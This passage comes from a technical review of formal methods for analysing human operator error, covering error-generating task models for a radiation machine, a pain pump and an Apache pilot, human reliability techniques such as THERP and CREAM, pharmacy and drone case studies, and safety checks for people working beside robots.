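| Waits | electron beam, ready | x-ray, due to change | out |
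| Presses B | treatment given | x-ray, due to change | out |

The operator makes one slip, pressing X instead of E, then notices it and does everything else correctly, including waiting until the screen shows that the beam is ready. The overdose happens because the machine reports that it is ready before the power level has changed. Bolton and colleagues then checked the same machine without this slip, and the property held, so this was the only single error of the kinds they generated that could cause the overdose.

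They repaired the model by making the beam ready only when the power level is correct. The property then held with caps of one, two, three and four errors.

Bolton and colleagues describe the failure as very similar to one in the real Therac-25. They knew about that failure beforehand and built the delay into the model themselves. The search showed that a single wrong key, promptly corrected, was enough to make the delay dangerous, and that the repair worked in the model. It did not reconstruct an accident, and the repair's success is not evidence about the real machine's software.

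The model also ends after one treatment, so it cannot show whether changing the mode between patients is dangerous. An operator makes this change without any slip when treating an electron beam patient straight after an x-ray patient.

### Slips that skip a whole activity

An interrupted nurse may skip a whole activity, such as setting the delay, and not just one key press. The 2012 method can represent this only as a series of separate errors, so the analyst has to raise the cap on errors. A high cap also allows many long sequences of random key presses that are of no interest to analysts.

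In 2013 Bolton and Bass, in *Generating Erroneous Human Behavior from Strategic Knowledge in Task Models*, proposed generating errors from the task model's conditions for starting, repeating and ending an activity. The new method lets the person fail to attend to a condition, which can lead to three kinds of slip:

- omission: the person treats an activity as done although its purpose has not been achieved
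- repetition: the person repeats an activity although its conditions do not call for it
- commission: the person starts an activity in the wrong situation, or after its purpose has already been achieved.

Each slip counts as one error, however many key presses it affects.

They applied the method to the simplified pain pump. The nurse enters a dose, a minimum delay between doses and an hourly limit. The model records each value only as correct or incorrect, which keeps it small. The safety property is that all three values match the prescription whenever the pump is delivering the drug.

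This held for a nurse who followed the task. When the nurse could make at most one error, the checker found a violation in 70 seconds. In that violation, the nurse enters the dose correctly, reaches the delay screen, skips changing the value and presses Enter. The nurse then enters the hourly limit correctly and starts the pump with the wrong delay.

The pump let the nurse review the prescription but did not require it. Bolton and Bass tried two repairs. One changed the pump so that it would not start until the nurse had reviewed any new or changed prescription. The other changed only the procedure, so that the nurse remembered whether a review had taken place and did one if not. A hospital could adopt the second repair without the manufacturer's help.

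| Repair | Cap of one error | Cap of two errors |
|---|---|---|
| Pump requires a review | holds (43.0 million states, 24 minutes) | fails |
| Procedure requires a review | holds (44.5 million states, 30 minutes) | fails |

The first failures with two errors were far-fetched, because the nurse had to mistake the delay screen for the one that offers a choice to start or review. Bolton and Bass removed that error and checked again. With the changed pump, the nurse skipped the delay both when entering the prescription and during the review. With the changed procedure, the nurse skipped the delay and then started the pump without a review. Bolton and Bass considered these failures much more plausible and saw no obvious way to prevent them.

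### Errors as broken transition rules

Neither method could find the problem the other had found. The first was better at generating stray key presses, and the second at generating lapses that affect whole activities. Bolton's 2017 taxonomy combined the two by classifying each error by which rule of the task model it breaks. In 2019 Bolton, Molinaro and Houser used the taxonomy to create a third way of generating errors in *A Formal Method for Assessing the Impact of Task-based Erroneous Human Behavior*.

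In EOFM, an activity normally changes from ready to executing only if

start ∧ precondition ∧ ¬completion

Here "start" means that the order of the task allows the activity to begin. An intrusion is the same change when this formula is false, which is when

¬start ∨ ¬precondition ∨ completion

The part that is true indicates what the person failed to attend to. If it is "¬start", the person has lost their place in the task. If it is "¬precondition", the person has not noticed that the situation is wrong for this activity. If it is "completion", the person has not noticed that the job is already done. The broken rule therefore describes both the visible error and the failure of attention behind it.

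The taxonomy treats the other errors in the same way:

| Error | Rule it breaks | Example at the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | An activity or action starts only when the task calls for it | The nurse presses "start" on the delay screen |
| Omission | An activity or action is done only after it has served its purpose | The nurse accepts the delay without setting it |
| Restart | An activity begins again only if its conditions call for a repeat | The nurse starts changing a value that is already correct |
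| Delay | An activity or action moves on when its conditions are met | The nurse does not respond to a prompt, and something else happens first |
| Substitution | An action passes the right value to the right place | The nurse enters the delay as the dose |
| Misremembering | A mental action stores the right value in the right place | The nurse reads "2" on the prescription and remembers "20" |

The translator adds a transition for each error beside the correct ones. For example, the correct rules let the nurse skip "change the displayed value" only if the display already shows the prescribed value. In simplified notation, the omission is

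change = ready ∧ set = executing ∧ value ≠ prescribed ∧ errors < max → change′ = done, errors′ = errors + 1

The condition "errors < max" caps the number of errors the person can make. Once the person has reached the maximum, only the correct transitions remain. The analyst can also restrict the errors to certain kinds or to certain parts of the task.

The published code template for intrusions joins the three parts of the formula with "and" where the published diagram has "or", so it would miss the case of a nurse who ignores only the precondition. If the translator follows the printed template, its proofs cover fewer errors than the taxonomy describes.

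### The first two machines again

Bolton and colleagues applied the combined method to the radiation machine and the pump, allowing at most one error. It found both of the earlier problems, and both repairs passed.

| Model | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation machine | overdose found (702,048 states, 2.71 seconds) | holds (685,632 states, 2.74 seconds) |
| Pain pump | wrong prescription found (12,811 seconds) | holds (1,198,592,964 states, 10,628 seconds) |

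As before, the repairs make the radiation machine check its power level before it allows treatment and make the pump require a review. The problems were already known, so finding them shows only that the new method covers what the two old ones did. But the new method also checked each repair against kinds of error that its designers had not tested. For the pump, the search took about three and a half hours to find the problem and almost three hours to prove that the repair worked.

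### Firing from an Apache helicopter

For the third case, which was new, Bolton and colleagues modelled how an Apache helicopter pilot flies between targets, identifies them and decides whether to fire. They took the tasks from a public US government report on a 1991 Gulf War incident in which an Apache fired on friendly forces.

In the model, a border divides the region, with friendly targets below it and hostile ones above. A flight computer stores up to four locations and displays two at a time. The pilot can add a location heard over the radio or measure one with a laser. Before firing, the pilot reads the target's location over the radio and waits for clearance. The safety property is

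G ¬(pilot fires ∧ target present ∧ helicopter below the border)

The property held for a pilot who made no errors. Bolton and colleagues then ran 56 checks, each allowing errors in only one activity or action, because a single check of the whole task would have returned only one path to friendly fire. The checks took just over 34 hours in total and found 39 errors that could lead to friendly fire.

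The 39 errors fall into ten patterns. In the most common pattern, which accounts for 23 errors, the pilot does something else instead of asking for clearance. In another, which accounts for six, the pilot remembers the wrong location, gets clearance for it and fires at a friendly target somewhere else. This second pattern matches real incidents with Apaches. The other nine patterns had no counterpart in the literature or accident reports. For example, the pilot may mistype a radioed location, fly to the wrong place and then get clearance for the right one.

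The match with real incidents is reassuring but weak evidence for the method, because the model came from a report on such an incident. The nine new patterns are possibilities that still need investigation, since Bolton and colleagues had no Apache to test them on and say only that they look plausible. There are also fewer than 39 separate design faults, because two of the errors consist of the pilot firing when the procedure does not call for it.

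Designers can still use the patterns to look for places where a safeguard might help. In 13 of the 39 errors, the pilot gets clearance for one location while the helicopter is at another. A computer that compared the two locations might catch these errors, though Bolton and colleagues did not test any fixes.

### What each extra error costs

The 2012 method becomes much slower as the cap on errors rises. Each extra permitted error adds another optional repetition and another optional wrong action to every action in the task. Each of these additions needs its own variables, and any one variable can triple the number of states. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu tested small tasks with caps from zero to eight and up to 16 available actions. The number of states and the checking time both grew roughly exponentially with the cap, and the largest test ran out of memory on a computer with 16 gigabytes.

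The 2013 and 2019 methods add transitions between existing states, and the only new variable is the counter. Suppose the person and the machine can be in N combinations of states if we ignore the counter. With a cap of M errors, the counter has M + 1 possible values, so the model has at most

N · (M + 1)

states. Once errors can already lead to every combination they are able to reach, raising the cap by one adds at most N states.

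In 2019, Bolton and colleagues tested three tasks with one, two and four actions, and raised the maximum number of errors from 0 to 16. The number of states grew close to linearly for all three. Each extra error added about 56 states for the smallest task, about 4,500 for the middle one and about 30 million for the largest, where it also added about two minutes of checking time.

Allowing any errors at all can add many states to a model, while raising the cap on errors adds fairly few. The 2013 model of the pump had about 4 million states without errors. With the required review and a cap of one slip it had 43 million, and with the wider range of errors in the 2019 method it had 1.2 billion. Analysts cannot combine the 2019 method with the faster EOFM translator from 2016, because the error method must let each activity go wrong separately.

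### What "safe for up to one error" means

If the repaired pump passes with a cap of one error, the prescription is correct on every path of the model on which the nurse makes at most one error of the generated kinds. The check covers such an error at every point in the task, combined with everything the pump can do, which is more than any experiment with nurses could cover.

A system that passes a check with one error may still be unsafe with two, as the 2013 checks of the pump showed. The two errors may also share a cause. A nurse who does not know what the delay setting is for may skip it during entry and again during the review. The method counts this as two errors, so a designer who treats two errors as a remote possibility will underestimate the danger.

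The result also depends on what counts as one error. The radiation machine passed with up to four errors in 2012, when each wrong or missing key press counted separately. In the 2013 method, one error can skip an entire activity, so allowing up to four errors in the 2012 method is not necessarily a stricter test than allowing up to one in the 2013 method.

The error counter never resets, so the cap applies to the whole run of the model. If the pump and the nurse return exactly to their starting state after each prescription, a proof for one error per run also covers one error per prescription. But if an error leaves a lasting change, such as a wrong value in the pump's memory, that change may combine with another error days later, and the proof does not cover that case.

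The checker may also miss some consequences of a single error, because an error can leave the modelled person in a situation for which the task has no next step. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu acknowledge that the checker then abandons the path, whereas a real person might restart the task, try another method or give up. Any of these responses could be dangerous.

None of the three case studies combines an operator's error with an equipment failure. Martinie and Palanque consider both together in *Fine Grain Modeling of Task Deviations*, because an operator who misunderstands a system failure may respond to it wrongly.

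Finally, the methods treat all errors alike. A check with a cap of one error gives a very unlikely slip the same weight as one that happens every week, and it ignores a pair of common slips. Researchers have since attached probabilities to generated errors to predict how often they occur. *Validation of a Formal Method for Human Error Rate Prediction* (Son, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) compares these predictions with the errors people made in an experiment based on a real electronic prescription system. The predictions agreed with the observed error rates, especially when the researchers left out errors in planning the task.

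## 2012 to 2021: how likely an operator's error is to cause a failure

Engineers often cannot fix every error that a model checker finds, and the check of the Apache pilot's tasks did not show which of its 39 errors pilots are likely to make. A check that lets a customer skip any step cannot distinguish the cash-first machine from the card-first one, because the customer can then lose a card at either. To choose between them, the engineer needs to know how often customers would lose a card at each.

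In *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior*, Bolton, Zheng and Kang (2021) therefore attached probabilities from human reliability analysis to the errors that EOFM can generate.

### THERP and HEART

The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for nuclear plants, treats a person much like a pump or valve that sometimes fails. The analyst breaks a task into parts, finds a basic error probability for each part, and adjusts it for "performance shaping factors" such as stress, time pressure and poor equipment.

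The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), from later in the 1980s, is quicker. The analyst picks one of a few general types of task and multiplies its error probability by a factor for each condition that makes errors more likely. For example, HEART gives an error probability of 0.003 for changing the state of a system by following a procedure with some checking. A shortage of time can multiply this by up to 11. An analyst who judges the shortage to be 40 per cent of the worst case multiplies by 1 + 0.4 × (11 − 1) = 5 and gets 0.015.

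Engineers can put such numbers into a plant's risk calculations beside the failure rates of its equipment. However, Zheng, Bolton and colleagues report in *The Development of A Next-Generation Human Reliability Analysis* that critics fault these methods for neglecting context, the organisation and errors of commission.

### CREAM and its conditions

Hollnagel, who had earlier classified errors by what an observer can see, published the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM) in 1998. It assumes that performance depends more on the situation than on the task. An expert rates nine conditions: the organisation, the physical surroundings, the equipment, the procedures, the number of simultaneous goals, the available time, the time of day, experience, and collaboration. Any of these can reduce performance or make no significant difference, and all except the number of goals and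 the time of day can also improve it.

In the basic version of CREAM, the numbers of good and bad conditions determine which of four "control modes" the person is in.

| Control mode | How the person chooses actions | Probability of error |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | after considering the whole situation | 0.000005 to 0.01 |
| Tactical | by following known procedures | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| Opportunistic | with incomplete planning | 0.01 to 0.5 |
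| Scrambled | almost at random | 0.1 to 1 |

These ranges are very wide. The strategic range runs from one error in 200,000 attempts to one in 100.

Two extended versions give single numbers instead. They start from a nominal probability for a particular failure of observation, interpretation, planning or execution, such as 0.07 for failing to notice something or 0.0005 for acting on the wrong object. The analyst then multiplies this by factors for the conditions. Tim Bedford and colleagues found that the three versions gave inconsistent results, and in 2013 they fitted one formula to CREAM's data:

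P = 10^(C + a·S² + b·S + c)

S is the number of conditions that improve performance minus the number that reduce it, so it runs from −9 to 7. C is the base-10 logarithm of the nominal probability, and a, b and c are fitted constants. Each of the four functions has its own values. For execution, C = −2.4120, a = 0.0065, b = −0.2860 and c = 0.4079.

The nominal probability of an execution error is 10^(−2.4120), or about 0.0039. If four more conditions help than hinder, S is 4 and the exponent is

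−2.4120 + 0.1040 − 1.1440 + 0.4079 = −3.0441

which gives a probability of about 0.0009. If good and bad conditions balance, S is 0, the exponent is −2.0041 and the probability is about 0.0099.

In balanced conditions the formula gives about 2.6 times the nominal probability, and it returns the nominal value only when S is about 1.5. This affects users of the method of Bolton and colleagues, because their program uses the nominal value when the analyst enters no score. An analyst who rates all nine conditions as neutral gets a probability of 0.0099, while one who skips the ratings gets 0.0039.

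At S = −7 the exponent is positive and the formula gives a "probability" of 2.07. The formula is a curve fitted to logarithms of probabilities, and nothing keeps its results below 1. Bolton and colleagues cap such results at 1, which makes them valid probabilities, but an operator who gets every action wrong is not believable. The formula is therefore least trustworthy in very bad conditions, such as a night-time emergency with a poor interface and too little time, which are often the conditions safety analysts most want to study.

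### Computing the probability of a failure

An error probability for one step is not yet the probability of an accident, because a later step may catch the error. Suppose a nurse enters a wrong dose with probability 0.01, and a colleague's check catches 90 per cent of wrong doses and sends the nurse back to the start. Let x be the probability that the pump eventually delivers a wrong dose. A wrong entry either slips through the check or leads to another attempt, so

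x = 0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9x)

and x is about 0.00101. This is a very small Markov chain, a model in which the current state alone determines the probability of each next state. Probabilistic model checking solves the corresponding equations for every state of a much larger model. PRISM, a free program that does this, accepts queries such as

P=? [ F (wrong dose delivered) ]

which asks for the probability that a wrong dose is eventually delivered.

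Some choices, such as which of two permitted steps a person does first, have no known probability. A model that includes such choices is a Markov decision process, and an exact check can find the highest and lowest probabilities of failure across all ways of making them.

Statistical model checking is an alternative that takes less computation. The program generates many random runs, counts the failures, and calculates a confidence interval for the probability of failure. Like any simulation, it can miss rare events.

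### Giving each task error a probability

Bolton and colleagues linked CREAM to the taxonomy that classifies errors by the task-model rule they break. The last column below shows the formula's results with S = 4, the score they used for cash machines.

| CREAM function | Errors in the task model | Probability at S = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | storing the wrong value in memory, or the right value in the wrong place | 0.0020 |
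| Interpretation | starting, skipping, restarting or delaying an activity after misjudging its conditions | 0.013 |
| Planning | any wrong start, omission, restart or delay of an activity, including from losing one's place | 0.0023 |
| Execution | performing the wrong physical action, missing one, or entering the wrong value | 0.0009 |

At every step of the model, each function fails or succeeds at random with its own probability. The person follows the task unless a relevant function fails, in which case they can make the corresponding errors. The analyst no longer needs to limit the number of errors, because long series of errors are possible but improbable.

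The result also depends on how the analyst writes the task, because the program draws at every step. Starting and ending an activity are separate steps, so dividing the same job into more activities will probably give the modelled person more chances to make an error.

### Two cash machines, with numbers

Bolton and colleagues tested the method on the cash-first and card-first machines. The modelled customer inserts the card, enters the PIN, chooses an amount, then takes the cash and the card as the machine presents them. They assumed S = 4 because most people know cash machines well, and 4 is the lowest score that normally corresponds to strategic control.

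The exact check ran for more than 24 hours on a computer with 128 gigabytes of memory before running out. Statistical checking of the cash-first machine took 37 seconds for 25,000 runs and estimated the probability of leaving something behind at 7.3 per cent, with a 99 per cent confidence interval from 6.9 to 7.8 per cent. The time grew in proportion to the number of runs, so statistical checking may be practical for larger models, but only when an estimate is good enough.

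| Result | Cash first | Card first |
|---|---|---|
| Customer leaves the card | 4.5% | significantly lower |
| Customer leaves the card or the cash | 7.3% | 6.4% |

The method ranks the two designs correctly, but the card-first machine reduces the total by only about an eighth. Bolton and colleagues report that its customers are predicted to leave the card about as often as the cash. The machine never presents both at once, so each error must be predicted in roughly 3 per cent of withdrawals. It is hard to believe that one customer in thirty leaves a card in a machine that will not dispense cash until the card is removed. Bolton and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions seem high, and suggest that people make fewer planning errors on such a familiar task.

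Bolton and colleagues compare the 4.5 per cent with experiments by Raj Ratwani and Gregory Trafton, in which people forgot a final step about 5 per cent of the time when the design encouraged that error. The agreement is promising but weak evidence, because it rests on one number from different tasks. Bolton and colleagues also say it is unclear from the literature how often people leave cards in cash machines. The agreement depends on the assumed score too, since changing S from 4 to 0 makes each execution error 11 times as likely and each interpretation error almost six times as likely.

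Bolton and colleagues argue that ranking the options correctly matters more than getting the absolute probability right. The cash machine example supports this, although the answer was already known. The pharmacy example is a harder test because an observational study had measured errors at each stage of the work.

### Errors in community pharmacies

*A Formal Human Reliability Analysis of a Community Pharmacy Dispensing Procedure* (Zheng, Bolton and colleagues, 2017) combined CREAM with probabilistic model checking to predict how often a patient gets a wrongly filled prescription. The simplified model, together with expected error rates for the parts it left out, gave a rate of 1.63 per cent. An observational study of 50 American pharmacies had found 1.7 per cent.

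The match became less impressive when they modelled the whole procedure, from the prescription's arrival to the conversation with the patient. The new model included prescriptions that arrive with mistakes, checks that send work back, and patients who notice errors. Its conditions varied with the time of day, based on records from a pharmacy in western New York. A second 2020 study, *Extended SAFPH℞ (Systems Analysis for Formal Pharmaceutical Human Reliability)* by Zheng, Bolton and Daly, applied all three versions of CREAM to the same procedure, with the same expert's ratings of the conditions.

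| Way of calculating the error rate | Prescriptions with an error |
|---|---|
| Basic CREAM, lower bound | 0.001% |
| Basic CREAM, geometric mean of the bounds | 0.05% |
| Basic CREAM, arithmetic mean of the bounds | 1.4% |
| Basic CREAM, upper bound | 2.9% |
| Extended CREAM, one factor for the control mode | 6.1% |
| Extended CREAM, a factor for each condition | 12.5% |

The highest prediction is about 12,000 times the lowest. The version that uses the most information about the pharmacy did worst. Zheng and colleagues traced this to its factors, which raised the error probability of five checking steps to 1 in the first period of the day. One of these steps, which compares the code on a stock bottle with the prescription, therefore passed every wrong bottle and rejected every right one, so the modelled pharmacist kept returning to the shelf until they picked a wrong bottle. The factors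 came from nuclear power data and may not suit pharmacies.

Of the six candidates that Zheng and colleagues compared with the observations, the arithmetic mean fitted best. They chose it using those observations, so it needs a test on new data. Because the lower bound is close to zero, the mean is almost exactly half the upper bound, and there is no psychological reason to expect the true value to be there.

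Even this best version did not rank the sources of error correctly. It predicted that 0.36 per cent of prescriptions would have an error from order entry, the same rate the observers found. But it predicted only 0.004 per cent for fetching the drug, while the observers found 0.56 per cent, which made fetching the second-largest source of error. This may be because the modelled pharmacy checks the code on every bottle and some of the observed pharmacies did not.

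This difference affects what a pharmacy should buy. According to the model, perfect counting would reduce the overall error rate from 1.44 to 1.06 per cent, while never picking a wrong bottle would hardly change it. Zheng and colleagues therefore suggest that automated dispensing could help greatly. But a pharmacy like those in the observational study might gain more from preventing wrong bottles.

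Published error rates vary too much to show which overall prediction is right. *Reliability Modelling of Dispensing Processes in Community Pharmacy* (Naybour, Remenyte-Prescott and Boyd, 2018) cites rates from 0.014 to 3.3 per cent per item, and many quite different predictions fit within that range.

### Planning a drone's route around its operator

An engineer can also use a probabilistic operator model to decide what the machine should do. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2015) models a drone that watches a road network. The drone flies itself, and the operator aims its camera. If the picture is bad, the operator tells the drone to circle again. At some points the operator also chooses the next road.

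The model represents the operator as a Markov chain. Workload is low or high with equal probability, and in one version of the model the operator gets a good picture 90 per cent of the time under low workload and 80 per cent under high. After ten camera tasks the operator becomes tired, and both figures fall by 30 per cent, to 63 and 56 per cent. A fresh operator therefore needs about 1.2 attempts per good picture on average, and a tired one about 1.7.

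PRISM combined this chain with a model of the drone's possible routes and calculated the best route for that operator. The combined model had about 60,000 states. For a mission to three places, the fastest plan took an expected 400 time units but entered dangerous zones 0.75 times on average. Avoiding the zones completely took at least 1,040 time units. An operator or commander can choose any compromise between speed and safety, and PRISM then produces the plan. The operator's habits in choosing roads changed these trade-offs more than fatigue did.

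Feng and colleagues had no data on real operators. They say their numbers are fictional, though consistent with general trends in research on human performance. The figures of 400 and 1,040 therefore illustrate the method and do not predict any real mission.

In a second version, they let the operator choose roads freely and looked for a drone plan that works even in the worst case. Because such an operator could send the drone in circles forever, they added a probability that the operator leaves the choice to the drone. They had to assume something about the operator to get a useful answer, just as an analyst has to restrict an operator who may press anything.

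### Where the probabilities come from

Many base rates come from old nuclear data or from experts' opinions. *Quantitative Assessment of Human Error Probabilities and PSF Multipliers for Railway* (Yang, Kang and Kim, 2026) still relied on experts for its base rates. To find better evidence for its own method, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) searched the research literature for data on human error and worked out how to generalise them. It released the resulting database in January 2025 as *The Integrated Human Event Analysis System*, followed in July by *A Human Error Handbook and Verification of IDHEAS-DATA*.

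Even with better base rates, the result still depends on the analyst's judgement. Suppose two analysts agree about eight of CREAM's conditions, but one thinks the equipment improves performance and the other thinks it reduces performance. If the first arrives at S = 4, the second arrives at S = 2, and their probabilities of an execution error are 0.0009 and 0.0028, a difference of about three times. A single expert rated everything in the pharmacy studies, which is normal for CREAM, and CREAM's documentation doesn't cover how to combine several experts' ratings.

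Two analyses of the same task may differ because of the methods or the people using them. In its US study of these methods, the NRC had several teams apply each one to separate the two effects. The comparison identified parts of the methods that analysts may apply differently, which can lead to different results.

### Whether errors are independent

In the cash machine model, each random draw is independent of the ones before it, so a customer who has just made a planning error is no more likely to make another. But real errors often share a cause, as the nurse's two failures to set the pump's delay did.

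THERP has five levels of dependence for this. The table gives the probability of the second error after the first has happened, where p is the second error's probability on its own. In the last column, each error has a probability of 0.01 on its own.

| Dependence | Probability of the second error after the first | Probability of both errors |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 0.0006 |
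| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 0.0015 |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 0.005 |
| Complete | 1 | 0.01 |

The choice of level can change the answer by a factor of 100, far more than most improvements in the base rates would. In the pharmacy model, a busy period can make errors more likely at several steps at once, which covers part of the problem. The model does not cover a pharmacist who misreads a drug's name and then misreads it the same way during the check.

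Researchers have not settled how to handle dependence between errors. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, revised the equations in the table. Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh, in *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, call dependence a critical source of uncertainty and replaced fixed levels of dependence with a network of causes, which updates the probability of a later error based on what the operator has already done.

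In its *Research Information Letter Report* (2025), the US regulator, the NRC, asked for comments on its own new guidance in November 2025. Under this guidance, analysts first decide whether two failures are independent, completely dependent or somewhere in between. For the cases in between, they work out how the first failure changes the situation in which the second could happen.

### Errors that a team makes together

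Crew members can correct each other's errors, but they can also lead each other to make them. In *TEAM-SimHRA*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue that the established methods assign one error probability to one operator, so they cannot represent a crew that defers to a mistaken supervisor. They simulated control-room crews with language models, giving each model a role, a rank and typical behaviour under stress.

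In the simulation of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the simulated crew kept the wrong diagnosis for 134.8 minutes, compared with 138 in reality. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the simulation lasted only about 150 minutes and another language model secretly corrected any crew member who began to recover in a way that did not fit the history. Even with these corrections, the simulations passed only 43.5 per cent of the realism tests for Three Mile Island and 52.6 per cent for Chernobyl.

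## 2012 to 2026: people who work beside robots

A robot arm can injure a person who never touches its controls. Most of the operators described so far sat in front of displays and keys, so a model needed to cover only what they read, remembered and pressed. When a person and a robot share a space, the model must also include the positions of the person's head and hands, the robot's speed, and whether the person has room to pull away. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* points out that people also tire during the day, grow less cautious as they get used to a machine, and differ so much that no model of a "typical" human exists.

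### Astronauts and rovers in Brahms

Some of the earliest formal checks of human-robot teams concerned astronauts. *Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2009 paper in which Rafael Bordini, Michael Fisher and Maarten Sierhuis combined a model of teamwork with model checking to analyse joint missions. Sierhuis had described Brahms, a language for simulating how people work, in his 2001 doctoral thesis.

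In Brahms, each person or robot is an agent with its own beliefs, which may differ from the facts. When an agent's beliefs match the conditions of a rule called a workframe, the agent starts an activity, which takes time. Suppose a rover drives to the next site once it believes that the astronaut has finished. If the astronaut reports "finished" and then goes back for a forgotten tool, the rover may leave too early. A model checker can find this order of events.

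In 2012 Richard Stocker, Louise Dennis, Clare Dixon and Fisher published a way to verify Brahms models of human-robot teams. Other researchers used Brahms for a robot that assists people at home. Vicentini, Askarpour and colleagues (2018), in *Safety Assessment of Collaborative Robotics through Automated Formal Verification*, describe how such a robot was checked against safety requirements with the model checker SPIN. They object that this kind of work pays little attention to physical contact, which can injure a person even when the robot waits for the right message. In 2020 Matt Webster and colleagues, including Stocker and Sierhuis, returned to astronauts and rovers.

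### Choosing a model for the factory floor

Askarpour (2020), in *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics*, reviewed the available models and found something lacking in each kind.

Cognitive architectures have been converted for use with model checkers, but the published conversions suit only the cases they were made for. Soar, one of these architectures, also performs one operation at a time, whereas a worker may signal to a robot while walking towards it. Programmable User Models, the approach behind Curzon and Blandford's rules, have more formal versions but still need a lot of adapting. Task models show the person's part in the job, but a small change in the job can force large changes in the model.

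Probabilistic models could show which hazards are too rare to justify an expensive safeguard, but they need data that hardly anyone has collected. Phones and cameras can record a worker crossing a room, but not the finer movements of changing a tool on a robot's arm.

Askarpour recommended a task model with errors and probabilities, and saw little value in modelling the thinking behind the errors, because injuries depend on what people do. That is reasonable for finding collisions but less so for preventing them, because the right remedy depends on the cause. The survey's verdicts need some care, since Askarpour's own earlier work is the only entry in the summary table marked as formal, able to represent errors and suitable for collaborative robots. The table also marks the 2019 version of Bolton's error method as not formalised, although its translator produces models for a model checker.

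### SAFER-HRC: loading a carving machine

Askarpour's earlier work was part of SAFER-HRC, a method developed with Dino Mandrioli, Matteo Rossi and Federico Vicentini for assessing robots that share a workspace with people. It combines models of the workspace, the robot, the person and the task with hazards taken from international safety standards. A program called Zot then searches for dangerous situations. If it finds one, a human assessor chooses a way to reduce the risk, such as a lower speed, adds it to the model and runs the search again.

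*Formal Model of Human Erroneous Behavior for Safety Analysis in Collaborative Robotics* (Askarpour, Mandrioli and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a robot arm that loads workpieces onto the pallet of a carving machine. A person screws each piece down. After the first carving, the person unscrews the piece, the robot moves it to a second position, and the person screws it down again for the second carving. The robot later takes the finished piece away, and the person inspects the work.

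The model divides the workspace into regions, the person into head, trunk and arms, and the robot into two arm links and a tool. It omits the person's legs because the robot arm is mounted on a hip-high platform and moves only above it. A hazard arises when a robot part and a body part are in the same region under certain conditions. The robot may hit the person suddenly, leaving them able to recoil, or trap them against another surface.

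Each hazard gets a risk score of 0, 1 or 2, based on factors such as how severe the injury would be and how easily the person could avoid it. For every robot part i, body part j and region k, the safety property requires that at all times

risk(i, j, k) < 2, or a risk reduction is active and risk(i, j, k) < 2 within α time units

where α is a limit that the analyst sets.

The modelled person can make three kinds of error:

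- timing errors, which are based on Hollnagel's phenotypes, such as repeating an action or starting it too early
- place errors, such as leaving the spot where an action is safe
- goal errors, in which the person does the right action badly, for example by leaving a workpiece loose.

Place errors are the main addition to the error methods for pumps and cockpits. In simplified notation, one occurs when

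action under way ∧ ¬(person where the action requires)

The team allowed at most four errors in a task of about twenty actions.

In one run, the person wandered into the area where the robot often moves, and Zot found several ways the person could be trapped. In another, the person inspected the work while the robot was approaching the pallet, and the robot could hit them. Without risk reduction, this hazard reached a score of 2. The team then limited the robot's force and its speed relative to the person whenever the score reached 1. When the team repeated the check, the person still inspected the work at the wrong time, but the score stayed below 2.

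A second case shows that an error can cause harm several steps later. A mobile robot served several workstations, so the team divided the floor into 23 regions with three heights each and added legs to the model of the person's body. The person stopped the robot to inspect a pallet but sent the "resume" signal while still walking to it. The signal came at step 3, and the robot's arm endangered the person's head and arms at step 8. Limits on force and speed reduced the risk, and a further rule restricted where robot parts could go at head height.

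Each check took between five and eight minutes but covered only 40 time steps in the first case and 60 in the second, so it could miss a hazard that takes more steps to develop. The repair also works partly by definition, because the scoring rules give a slower, weaker robot a lower severity. Measurements of impacts on the body would be needed to show whether the chosen limits would prevent an injury.

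The coarse regions can also cause false alarms. *Co-Simulation of Human-Robot Collaboration* (Askarpour, Rossi and Tiryakiler, 2020) replayed Zot's results in a 3D simulator for a task in which a robot fetches a part and hands it to a person. Some reported hazards looked harmless, probably because an arm and a gripper can be in the same region without being close enough to touch. The simulator showed no dangerous contact that Zot had missed. Smaller regions would reduce the false alarms but increase the number of states.

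### A patient who follows a robot

Zot's discrete steps suit tasks involving screws and pallets better than they suit fatigue, which builds up gradually. In *Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues (2020) therefore modelled a hospital patient as a hybrid automaton, a state machine in which quantities such as distance and fatigue change continuously within each state. The patient follows a robot down a corridor and has three states: walking, resting and, once fatigue reaches 1, unconscious.

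During a walk of t seconds fatigue rises by

1 − e^(−λt)

and during a rest of t seconds it falls by the same formula with a recovery rate μ in place of λ. The team set both rates to 0.005 per second. A patient who walks for five minutes then has a fatigue of 0.78. Two minutes of rest bring it down to 0.33, and on the next walk the patient collapses in less than four minutes. A fully rested patient lasts about 15 minutes. (Strictly, the formula then gives 0.99 and never quite reaches 1, so the exact moment of collapse depends on rounding.)

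The robot starts and stops at random times and sometimes recharges its battery. Lestingi and colleagues used statistical model checking, which estimates probabilities from random runs, to find how likely the patient is to collapse while the robot is moving. The probability was negligible for the first five minutes and passed 90 per cent after two hours.

These figures are for a modelled patient who walks whenever the robot moves and never asks to stop. The study included no trials with people, and the team assumed the fatigue rates. The result is a good argument against a robot that ignores tiredness, but it does not predict what would happen in a hospital. The team suggested that the robot could detect tiredness by checking whether the patient was falling behind. Their model could not test this, because the modelled patient walks at the same speed however tired they are.

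In later models, people could depart from the plan in more ways. Lestingi, Manglaviti and colleagues, in *Analyzing the impact of human errors on interactive service robotic scenarios*, added several types of human error to healthcare scenarios and let the designer set how likely each one is. This is close to the combination Askarpour had recommended.

### Requirements for a robot that dresses people

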